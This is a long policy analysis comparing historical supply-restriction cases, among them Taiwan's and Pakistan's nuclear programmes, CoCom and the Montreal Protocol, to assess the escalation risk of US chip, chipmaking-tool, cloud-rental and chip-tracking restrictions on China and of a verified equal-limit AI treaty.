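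1. In November 1972 American intelligence estimated that Taiwan wanted to be able to build and test a bomb, and that a research reactor from Canada could produce plutonium for two a year.
2. In 1973 Taiwan discussed buying a reprocessing plant from Belgian and French companies. An American team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and the foreign minister said Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea.
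3. In 1976 the Americans found new evidence of reprocessing work. Taiwan promised in writing to end it, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo publicly renounced nuclear weapons.
4. In early 1977 inspectors discovered an opening in the research reactor's fuel pond that international monitoring did not cover. The United States demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, hand over its plutonium and drop any work the Americans thought could help to make a bomb. Chiang agreed.
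5. In 1978 an American team suspected a secret enrichment project at a military institute. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and then gave a broader promise.
6. In January 1988 the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute disappeared with his family. He had been spying for the CIA. The Americans found equipment for handling plutonium that broke the earlier agreements, and Taiwan had to dismantle it and close the reactor.

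Fuel was a large part of the American leverage. Taiwan imported over 80% of its energy. At a meeting in 1977, most officials said Taiwan had to accept the American terms. According to Miller, they reasoned that nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and that the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan also depended on American protection against China.

The inspections mattered as much as the threat. In 1973 and 1976, Taiwan's promises ended the immediate argument, but the work went on. A supplier with no inspectors on the ground and no spy in the institute would probably have believed those promises.

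Taiwan offered to pay for American scientists to live on the island and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. Few governments would make that offer, and a rival would not.

### Why Pakistan got the bomb

Pakistan started its weapons programme in January 1972, soon after losing a war with India. Like South Korea, it had a Canadian power reactor and wanted a French reprocessing plant. Canada stopped supplying fuel and spare parts in 1976, and France withdrew from the deal two years later under American pressure. The suppliers had blocked the same route as in South Korea.

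But Pakistan had another route, through uranium enrichment. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a contractor to a uranium-enrichment company in the Netherlands, came home in 1975 with designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. His buyers ordered parts from European companies, often choosing ones that export rules did not yet cover. Pakistan also learned to make its own fuel for the Canadian reactor, so the reactor kept running after the outside supply ended.

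The American threat then lost its credibility. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s, but it needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. It waived the sanctions and in 1981 agreed to a $3.2 billion aid package. In the inequality above, *p*<sub>go</sub> had fallen close to zero. When the United States cut off aid again in 1990, Pakistan already had what it needed for a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

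Inducements failed for a similar reason. In 1976 Kissinger offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it gave up the French plant. Andrew Coe, a reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, argues that Pakistan expected to get American benefits whether it stopped or not. Miller thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked. Pakistan feared India more than it feared losing American aid, so an offer that did nothing about India was unlikely to be enough.

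Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* examines South Korea, Pakistan and two other cases from the 1970s, and concludes that optimism about American influence is misplaced. That seems too pessimistic about South Korea, where pressure from suppliers worked on a state that the United States protected. But the comparison supports part of the conclusion, because pressure failed on Pakistan, which the United States needed.

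### What the suppliers' agreements added

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. Without such an agreement, a buyer that disliked one seller's conditions could buy from another.

The group was slow to tighten its rules. In 1978 the United States began to require buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, including those built without American help. The group adopted that condition only in 1992. Jayita Sarkar, a historian who also contributed to the work by Saunders and colleagues, stresses that European exporters were hard to control in the 1970s and 1980s because the technology had civilian uses and companies wanted the sales.

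Miller's count of transfers is more encouraging. Before 1980, America's European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries, including Pakistan, Iraq and Israel. There is no clear case of a European government supporting such a transfer since. Miller doubts that export rules achieve much without sanctions to enforce them, but the agreement at least made it less likely that a customer cut off by one supplier would turn to another.

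Private smuggling and domestic production remained possible. Miller describes research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest skills could build centrifuges itself, probably without outsiders noticing. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. It was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended its programme.

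The suppliers' group included the Soviet Union from the start. Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the two superpowers in effect colluded, each willing to keep nuclear weapons from its allies as long as the other did the same. If Coe and Vaynman are right, then in the most successful system for controlling a dangerous technology, the two main rivals restricted everyone else and kept their own weapons.

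### CoCom and the Soviet Union

CoCom, short for the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the main case of supply control against a rival superpower. The United States and its allies set it up in Paris in 1949, and it began work the next year. Every NATO country except Iceland eventually joined, as did Japan and Australia, for a total of 17 members. They kept shared lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses, and agreed not to sell the listed items to communist countries without permission. CoCom had no founding treaty, and any member could veto a change to the lists or an exception for a particular sale.

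The embargo's clearest effect was on computing. In 1967 the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The first Soviet copies appeared in 1972, two years after IBM announced the next generation. CoCom made it harder to buy the computers, their parts and the machines needed to make them, but it was only one cause of the delay. Soviet factories had little competition and poor access to one another's work, so Soviet computing would probably have lagged anyway.

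The Soviet Union also got around the embargo. In 1981 a KGB officer gave France thousands of documents about a huge operation to steal and secretly buy Western technology. American intelligence thought in the 1980s that this had narrowed the gap in microelectronics by several years. The embargo did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the United States in nuclear weapons, which depended less on the most advanced computers.

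The allies quarrelled about CoCom for as long as it existed. Western Europe traded more with the East than the United States did and wanted a shorter list of embargoed goods. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut aid to countries that sold these goods, but presidents kept granting exceptions. The members shortened the list considerably in 1954. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter rules that members had applied to China during the Korean War, and others followed.

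The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 President Reagan forbade European companies to supply American-designed equipment for it, even equipment made in Europe. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. The Europeans had a strong reply to American complaints, because the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

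These disputes weakened the embargo, but they may also have made it safer. Every member had a veto, so the list of restricted goods had to stay short enough to satisfy members that wanted to trade. The Soviet Union could still buy food, consumer goods and a lot of ordinary machinery.

The Soviet Union did retaliate at least once. In 1949, after the United States had begun to restrict exports, it sharply cut its shipments of manganese, a metal that steelmakers need. Before the embargo it had supplied about a third of America's manganese imports. American companies found other suppliers, including India and South Africa, and the dispute went no further. China's rare earths are much harder to replace.

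Several features of CoCom's embargo help explain why it did not lead to war. It came with no demand or deadline, so Soviet leaders never had to choose between fighting and giving in. The Soviet Union traded little with the West and produced its own oil and steel, so the embargo slowed its progress but did not threaten to halt its armed forces, as the American oil embargo of 1941 had threatened to halt Japan's. CoCom's embargo also began before the Soviet Union had come to depend on the restricted goods.

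CoCom shows that an embargo between nuclear powers can last for decades without leading to war, but not how severe one can safely be. Nuclear weapons also discouraged war, and might have done so even if the embargo had been much harsher.

### The ozone treaty and the airline levy

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The treaty required its members to reduce their production and use of these chemicals. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and importing some products that contained CFCs from them.

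A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing both its suppliers and its customers, because the protocol restricted members' trade with non-members. No government retaliated or brought a formal trade dispute against these restrictions. Members rarely had to use them, because almost every country joined. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

The EU tried to use access to its market in a similar way. From 1 January 2012 it required airlines to hand over permits for the carbon dioxide from every flight that landed in or took off from Europe. The rule covered the whole flight, so an airline flying from Beijing to Paris would need permits for emissions over China. The direct cost was small. Airlines would get about 85% of the permits free in the first year, and a long-haul ticket would have cost only a few euros more.

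Other governments objected to the principle. In November 2011, 26 of the 36 council members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, called on the EU to exempt foreign airlines. In February 2012 a group of states met in Moscow and drew up a list of countermeasures. China forbade its airlines to take part, and Airbus said China was holding up orders for dozens of the company's jets. The US Congress moved to let the government keep American airlines out too.

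The EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents in November 2012. It said it was giving ICAO time to agree on a worldwide scheme, and ICAO agreed on a weaker one in 2016. The EU kept the rule for flights within Europe, and nobody retaliated over that.

The EU's rule and the Montreal Protocol both protected the environment, so a good cause alone doesn't prevent retaliation. The number of countries doesn't explain the difference either, because 30 European countries supported the EU's rule, while only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on its first day.

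The signatories' share of the market mattered more. The protocol could take effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so anyone who retaliated would have faced most of the world's buyers and sellers together. The EU, by contrast, faced opposition from the United States, China, India and Russia. Airlines from those countries needed European airports, but Europe's airlines and aircraft makers depended on those countries too.

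The UN's environment programme had organised the ozone negotiations, so countries that disliked the rules had a chance to change them. In the aviation case, by contrast, opponents of the EU organised mainly through the UN's aviation agency. This fits Mertens's finding that backing from an international organisation reduces retaliation, especially against weaker senders.

The ozone treaty also paid poorer countries to join. China and India had stayed out in 1987 because they did not want to give up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. The treaty already gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 its members added a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, to rise to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

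The extra $80 million helped to bring in countries with more than a third of the world's people, though the trade limits also gave them a reason to join. Without the fund, the same limits would have looked like an attempt to keep poor countries poor, and China and India were large enough to build their own CFC industries.

The treaty had another advantage that is hard to copy. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs and expected to sell them, so its members did not have to give up refrigeration. Smugglers still sold large amounts of CFCs in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one banned chemical, which they later traced partly to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists found them by measuring CFCs in the air, a method that cannot detect a hidden AI project.

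### Can the target believe that relief will follow?

A target has little reason to give in if it expects punishment either way. As an invented example, suppose a government values its weapons at 4 units, sanctions would do it 10 units of harm, and it sees an 80% chance of sanctions if it refuses to give in.

| Chance of sanctions after it stops | What it saves by stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|
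| 10% | (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7 | Stops, because 7 is more than 4 |
| 50% | (0.8 − 0.5) × 10 = 3 | Carries on, because 3 is less than 4 |

The sanctions are equally harsh in both rows. In the second row, the sender could change the target's decision by raising the cost of sanctions from 10 to more than 13, but it would be more efficient to leave the cost at 10 and convince the target that the chance of sanctions after it stops is below 40%.

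In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa faced sanctions over both its nuclear programme and apartheid. Its leaders believed that giving up nuclear weapons would not end the sanctions, and they built the bomb.

CNAS lists four later cases in which the United States damaged its own assurances:

- Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after 1991, but severe sanctions stayed in place, and in 2003 the United States invaded.
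- North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 agreement. The United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium, and the agreement collapsed.
- Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped to overthrow its government.
- Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying.

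These governments differed greatly, and North Korea also broke the spirit of its agreement. But the next government considering a deal can see what happened in all of these cases. Miller suggests making sanctions relief quick and useful, sometimes lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons, and consulting Congress so that a later administration is less likely to undo an agreement.

A promise of relief from restrictions is easiest to believe when the country making it gains by keeping it. American and Canadian companies made money by selling reactors and fuel to South Korea and Taiwan, so relief also benefited the suppliers. A promise to a rival is harder to believe, because the goods may help the rival overtake the supplier. It becomes less believable as the goods become more valuable.

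### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main cases on seven conditions that might explain why some went better than others. "Early" means the suppliers acted before the target had the capability or a good substitute. "Accepted" means most of the governments concerned regarded the restriction as legitimate.

| Case | Dependent target | Early | Broad coalition | Accepted | Inducement | Limited aim | Credible relief | Result |
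|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Main suppliers | Mostly | Reactors and a loan | Yes | Yes | Gave up the plant |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Main suppliers | Mostly | Reactor fuel | Yes | Mostly | Stopped after repeated pressure |
| Pakistan | Partly | Partly | Leaky | Partly | Too small | Yes | Irrelevant once the US waived sanctions | Built the bomb |
| South Africa | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Little | No | No | Built the bomb |
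| CoCom | No | Yes | Main suppliers | Not by the target | No | Mostly | No | Delay without war |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Fund and extra time | Yes | Yes | Nearly everyone complied |
| EU airline levy | Partly | Yes | No | No | Free permits | No | Partly | Suspended |

In all three cases where the target changed course, it depended on the supply, was offered an inducement, faced a limited demand, and could mostly believe that the restrictions would be eased if it complied. CoCom met only some of these conditions, but it needed fewer because it aimed to deny goods to its targets rather than change their behavior.

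Seven cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since several of the conditions tend to occur together. A supplier that protects a country, for instance, usually has leverage over it and a reason to treat it well. Some of the entries are also matters of judgement. Pakistan's leaders are unlikely to have seen the American aim as limited, because they thought their country needed the bomb to survive.

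### Which conditions fit China?

**China's dependence partly matches that of Taiwan and South Korea.** China still needs foreign chipmaking machines, memory and rented chips. But it doesn't rely on the United States for protection, as they did, and it has means of retaliating that neither of them had.

**Early action is still possible for only some goals.** It is too late to deter China from building an advanced AI industry, and the record of 3 successes in 22 cases suggests how hard it would be to reverse one. It may not be too late to deter a step that nobody has taken, such as training a system far beyond an agreed limit. Miller's evidence on threats is more relevant to deterring such a step, but it comes from states that depended on the United States.

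**A coalition of suppliers is possible.** The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control most of what China can't make. This group is smaller than CoCom, so it may be easier to hold together. But like CoCom's members, these countries earn different amounts from the trade and will disagree about how much of it to give up.

**American chip controls have a weaker claim to legitimacy than the Montreal Protocol had.** The Protocol limited its own members, and China helped to improve the terms before it joined. The chip controls restrict China but not what American companies can build. China can compare them to the airline levy, in which a group of states applied its own rules to everyone else. Only an agreement that also bound the United States could have the kind of acceptance the ozone treaty had.

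**The United States can choose to offer inducements and limit its aim.** China's strength doesn't prevent it from offering something valuable or restricting only a short list of goods. But the offer would have to be larger than the ones that worked on South Korea and Taiwan, and China would have to believe that the list will stay short, even though the United States has lengthened it several times since 2022.

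**Credible relief is the condition that chip controls meet least well.** China has seen the American record with Iran and Libya, and the reversals over Nvidia's chips. Advanced chips would also strengthen a rival of the United States, so China has reason to expect a later American government to withhold them again. A promise not to add restrictions would be easier to believe, because the United States could keep it without handing anything over.

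A supplier has cut China off before. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons, but in June 1959 it refused to deliver a sample bomb, and the next year it withdrew its experts. China continued alone, using some of the equipment and training it had already received, and named the project "596" after the year and month of the refusal. It tested its first bomb in October 1964.

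## Which compute restrictions carry the least risk of escalation?

Equal limits on the United States and China, under an agreement that each can verify, would probably carry the least risk of escalation. But neither government is negotiating such an agreement, and some of the technology for verifying compliance doesn't exist yet. The safest measure the United States can take without China's consent is probably to keep renting computing power to Chinese companies and cut off only those that break stated conditions. The riskiest measure now before Congress is a limit on servicing the chipmaking machines that China already has, because it could halt working factories.

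| Design | What the target loses | What it gains | What it can do in return | Time to reverse | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips | New foreign chips | Customers for its own chipmakers | Withhold minerals, smuggle, buy at home | Days for a licence rule, much longer for a law | Slows the target only |
| Deny chipmaking machines | Future factories, and present ones if servicing stops | Customers for its own toolmakers | Withhold minerals, punish the allied suppliers | Years, because factories take time to build | Slows the target for longer |
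| Rent out computing power | Some independence | Compute it can't make itself | Move to domestic chips | Minutes | Lets the supplier see some uses |
| Sell chips with conditions | Smuggled chips, some secrecy | Legal chips, if the seller offers them | Refuse the chips or fool the checks | Days for software, never for chips already sold | Makes chips easier to count |
| Equal limits | The right to train the largest models | The same limit on its rival | Leave the agreement | As soon as a member leaves | Slows everyone |

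Three American bills, none of them law yet, contain versions of these designs. The AI Overwatch Act covers chips and rented access to them, the MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act covers location checks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill.

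### Denying chips

The AI Overwatch Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.

China would lose little from this ban at first, because it can't legally buy Blackwell chips now and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 there. China's record suggests that it retaliates mainly when many companies suffer immediately. If so, this ban is unlikely to provoke a strong response on its own.

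The bill's larger drawback is that for 18 months the president could not offer Blackwell chips in return for a limit on AI. Requiring a ban by law makes American promises of relief less believable, although laws requiring penalties once strengthened American threats against nuclear programmes. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the president lift the ban if China joined a verified agreement.

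Critics disagree about what is wrong with denying chips. Huang told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that limits on compute miss many dangerous uses. Ukraine's army, for example, runs small AI models on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. This is a good reason not to expect chip denial to stop military AI, but it is a weaker objection when the danger is losing control of extremely capable systems, because those have so far needed the most compute to train.

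### Denying the machines

The MATCH Act targets deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older technology than the extreme ultraviolet machines that China already can't buy. As introduced in April 2026, it would ban DUV exports to all of China and place tighter restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

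The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to adopt the same rules. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, if these countries refused, the United States would have to extend its jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools that contain American technology. Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) says the sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" machines they can't build themselves. The sponsors also think the administration has been too slow. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the administration had not substantively updated the equipment controls since December 2024.

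Chip controls have deprived China of more compute than they have led it to build, mainly because of the controls on chipmaking machines, so tightening those could add a lot of delay. But the bill also covers servicing, and without regular maintenance and spare parts for its lithography machines, a working factory gradually stops. Negotiators have softened the servicing provision, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools. The effect would then depend on how often officials refused, much as American officials decided in 1941 how complete the oil embargo on Japan would be.

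China could restrict mineral exports, as it has before, or punish the allies, as it did when it cut off supplies of Nexperia chips. Its embassy in Washington objected to all three bills in July, warning against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The allies are unhappy too. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. The Dutch government says each country should decide its own export controls, and members of parliament from several sides have urged it to resist, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML also argues that a blockade would make China's own toolmakers advance faster. The company has an obvious interest in saying so,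 but a blockade probably would have that effect. It is unclear whether those toolmakers need three years to catch up or fifteen.

A coalition formed under a 150-day ultimatum resembles Reagan's failed pipeline ban more than CoCom, in which every member had a veto. A less risky restriction would cover only new machines, leave existing factories alone and let the suppliers write the list together. It would deny China less, but the suppliers would be more likely to enforce it.

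### Renting out computing power

A supplier that rents out chips can cut off a Chinese customer within minutes and restore access just as fast. The customer gets to use chips that China can't make, and has less reason to switch to Huawei as long as the service is reliable.

Renting out chips also gives the supplier some information about how customers use them. Ansari reports that cloud companies' billing records already include chip-hours and power use, and that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work, and even honest customers would set off false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software correctly classifies 95% of both training runs and other jobs. It would flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs. Because about half the flags would be wrong, a flag would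 justify questioning a customer but not cutting them off.

Renting out chips instead of selling them does little to deny a country advanced AI, because a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on owned chips. The United States is therefore moving to restrict remote access, through its rule of November 2026 and similar language in the AI Overwatch Act. But the rule requires a licence for large-scale access rather than banning it, so officials could still allow access on conditions by licensing data centres that report large training runs. The rule's exemption for recommender systems already works this way on a small scale, because it comes with reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

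China's government has tolerated this dependence so far, since it told companies to keep their Nvidia chips abroad. It would probably object if foreign suppliers had to inspect the contents of Chinese models. Reporting only the size and length of a training run would reveal less and still be enough to enforce a limit on training compute.

### Selling chips with location checks

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them. Smuggling is common enough that Jensen Huang admitted it to senators: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

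The most discussed mechanism measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key, which proves its identity, and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 × *t*/2 kilometres away.

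If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so they can make a chip look farther away than it is but not nearer.

A smuggler who extracted the secret key could still leave a small computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in China. The method also can't detect chips that are switched off in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates it as highly feasible but imprecise, and estimates that it would take two to four years to build. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that about one year is enough, because the method can use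 features that chips already have.

The chip industry was more pessimistic in public. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has since weakened the association's argument, because it will require "neoclouds", the newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its location software outside the United States (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)).

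The bill may be too weak for other reasons. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose any one of several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits, which give smugglers time to prepare. That worry is realistic, because American prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers while the real servers were already in China.

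Avellar and Grunewald recommend running delay checks all the time and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. They also suggest asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, which could work well with small samples. If an owner has secretly sold 10% of its chips, the chance that 30 random requests miss every one of them is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%.

### China's objections to location checks

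In August 2025, soon after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster claimed that the company's chips could contain a "remote shutdown" function. Nvidia denied this and argued publicly against building kill switches into chips.

The fear of a shutdown is reasonable even if no current chip has a shutdown switch, because some Western researchers propose one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would detect their location and restrict their operation in places under export controls. A list of chip locations could also help an attacker choose targets, and Americans have discussed strikes on Chinese data centres.

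These objections apply much less to a check that only reports which country a chip is in and can't switch the chip off. China would mainly lose smuggled chips, and it can't easily defend smuggling in public. It would most likely respond by telling companies not to buy tracked chips, as it did with the H200. That wouldn't be an escalation, though it would be a loss for anyone who wants China to depend on American chips.

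A seller could also demand safety standards, such as tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release. The current conditions on H200 licences limit quantities and remote users, but not how the buyer develops AI. To import chips under a general authorisation, some data centres already have to keep chip inventories and report twice a year, and officials could add safety reports to those requirements. But safety standards are easier to enforce on rented chips than on sold ones, because a seller that has delivered the chips can punish a broken promise only by refusing the next order.

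### Equal limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an agreement that would apply the same ceilings on training to the United States and China, which would jointly lead its governing council. The agreement would keep China from overtaking the United States and the United States from extending its lead. This would remove the main grievance against chip controls, that they hold back only one side.

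The draft would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. By the earlier calculation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the proposed ceiling on training, but only about 18 days to reach the lower threshold at which monitoring begins. Small hidden clusters could therefore do some forbidden work, but not the most dangerous kind, unless better algorithms reduced the compute it needs.

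The researchers admit that under their agreement the United States would lose its lead, industry would be burdened, and inspectors might learn secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse and that an American pause on its own would gain only about six months. Members of the agreement would also restrict AI research and, if necessary, disrupt superintelligence projects outside it. This would shift some of the risk of escalation from China to countries that refuse to join.

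Verification is the hardest part of a treaty. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. One is a meter inside the chip that counts operations and stops the chip when it reaches its allowance. A proposed design would use up to 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would have fewer than 400 million transistors, or under 0.5% of the number in an H100. The blocks would fit on the chip, but nobody has a working prototype. Development would take 18 months to four years, and enough of the world's chips would have the meter only four years after that.

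Until then, an agreement would need inspectors with continuous physical access to data centres in both countries. China might accept location checks more readily under such an agreement, because they would cover American chips too and a joint body could run the servers.

### A threat to cut off compute

Suppose the two countries agree on a ceiling for training runs. Chinese companies rent a lot of compute in South-East Asia, and the United States threatens to cut them off if China breaks the ceiling. The earlier inequality for nuclear sanctions applies here too, with *B* as China's gain from breaking the limit and *C* as the harm that a cut-off would do. The chance of a cut-off now depends on three other quantities:

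- *d* is the chance that inspectors detect a breach.
- *q* is the chance that the United States carries out its threat after they do.
- *r* is the chance that it cuts China off when they have found nothing.

If China complies, the chance of a cut-off is *r*. If it cheats, the chance is *dq* + (1 − *d*)*r*. The difference between the two is *d*(*q* − *r*), so China has reason to comply if

$$d\,(q - r)\,C > B$$

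In this invented example, *B* is 4 units and *C* is 10.

| | *d* | *q* | *r* | Expected penalty for cheating | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.4 | Complies |
| Poor inspection | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.2 | Cheats |
| Doubtful threat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.2 | Cheats |
| Doubtful promise | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.2 | Cheats |

Raising *r* does as much damage as lowering *q* by the same amount. If a government's unpredictability makes its threats more frightening but also makes China less sure of keeping its access when it complies, the government gains nothing.

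China will believe the threat only if the cut-off reaches the compute that matters. The cut-off would immediately reach rented chips, but not chips that China makes or already owns. By 2030, the time China needs to replace the rented chips might fall from nearly three years to two or three months. If *C* is proportional to that time, it would fall from 10 to less than 1. *C* would then be smaller than *B*, so no amount of resolve would make the threat work.

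The United States must also be able to withstand the consequences of carrying out the threat. In 2025 it lifted its restriction on the H20 while it was short of Chinese magnets, so China has reason to think the United States would give way again. A one-year reserve of magnets might therefore make the threat more credible than a tougher speech would. The countries that host the data centres would also have to cooperate, even though their companies would lose the rent.

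Somebody also has to decide whether a breach has happened. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes an agreement's technical checks from the institution that settles disputes and punishes violations, and good checks can't replace that institution. If the rented access continues unless both governments vote to end it, China can veto its own punishment and *q* is close to zero. If access ends unless both vote to renew it, the United States can cut China off at will and *r* is high. An independent panel of inspectors with a deadline for ruling would avoid both problems if both governments trusted it.

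China will believe the promise only if the United States gains more from restoring access than from withholding it. In the earlier invented example of a linked deal, the United States gained 6 units from a limit on Chinese training and lost 4 by ending chip controls. If China may leave the agreement whenever the United States cuts it off without cause, a cutoff would lose the United States 6 units and regain only 4, so it has good reason to keep its word. But an American government might value denying access at more than 6 if it thought it was about to win a decisive lead, so the promise is least believable when AI is advancing fastest.

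American politics weakens the promise further. Gupta and Reddie blame the American reversals of 2025 on the lack of a settled definition of the danger the rules are meant to prevent, which leaves each threshold open to renegotiation. Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress could also block new licences after the president had promised them. Congress would need to approve the terms for restoring access at the same time as the agreement, rather than after a dispute. The two sides could also restore access in stages, so that neither has to trust the other with everything at once.

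The threat of a compute cutoff is supposed to apply to any party that breaks the limit, but China can't cut off the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could, because American companies need their factories and machines, but all three rely on American protection and are unlikely to try. China could realistically respond only by withholding magnets or leaving the agreement. The agreement could authorise withholding magnets as a penalty, with the same inspectors and deadline as for a compute cutoff. China could then respond proportionately to American cheating without starting to race.
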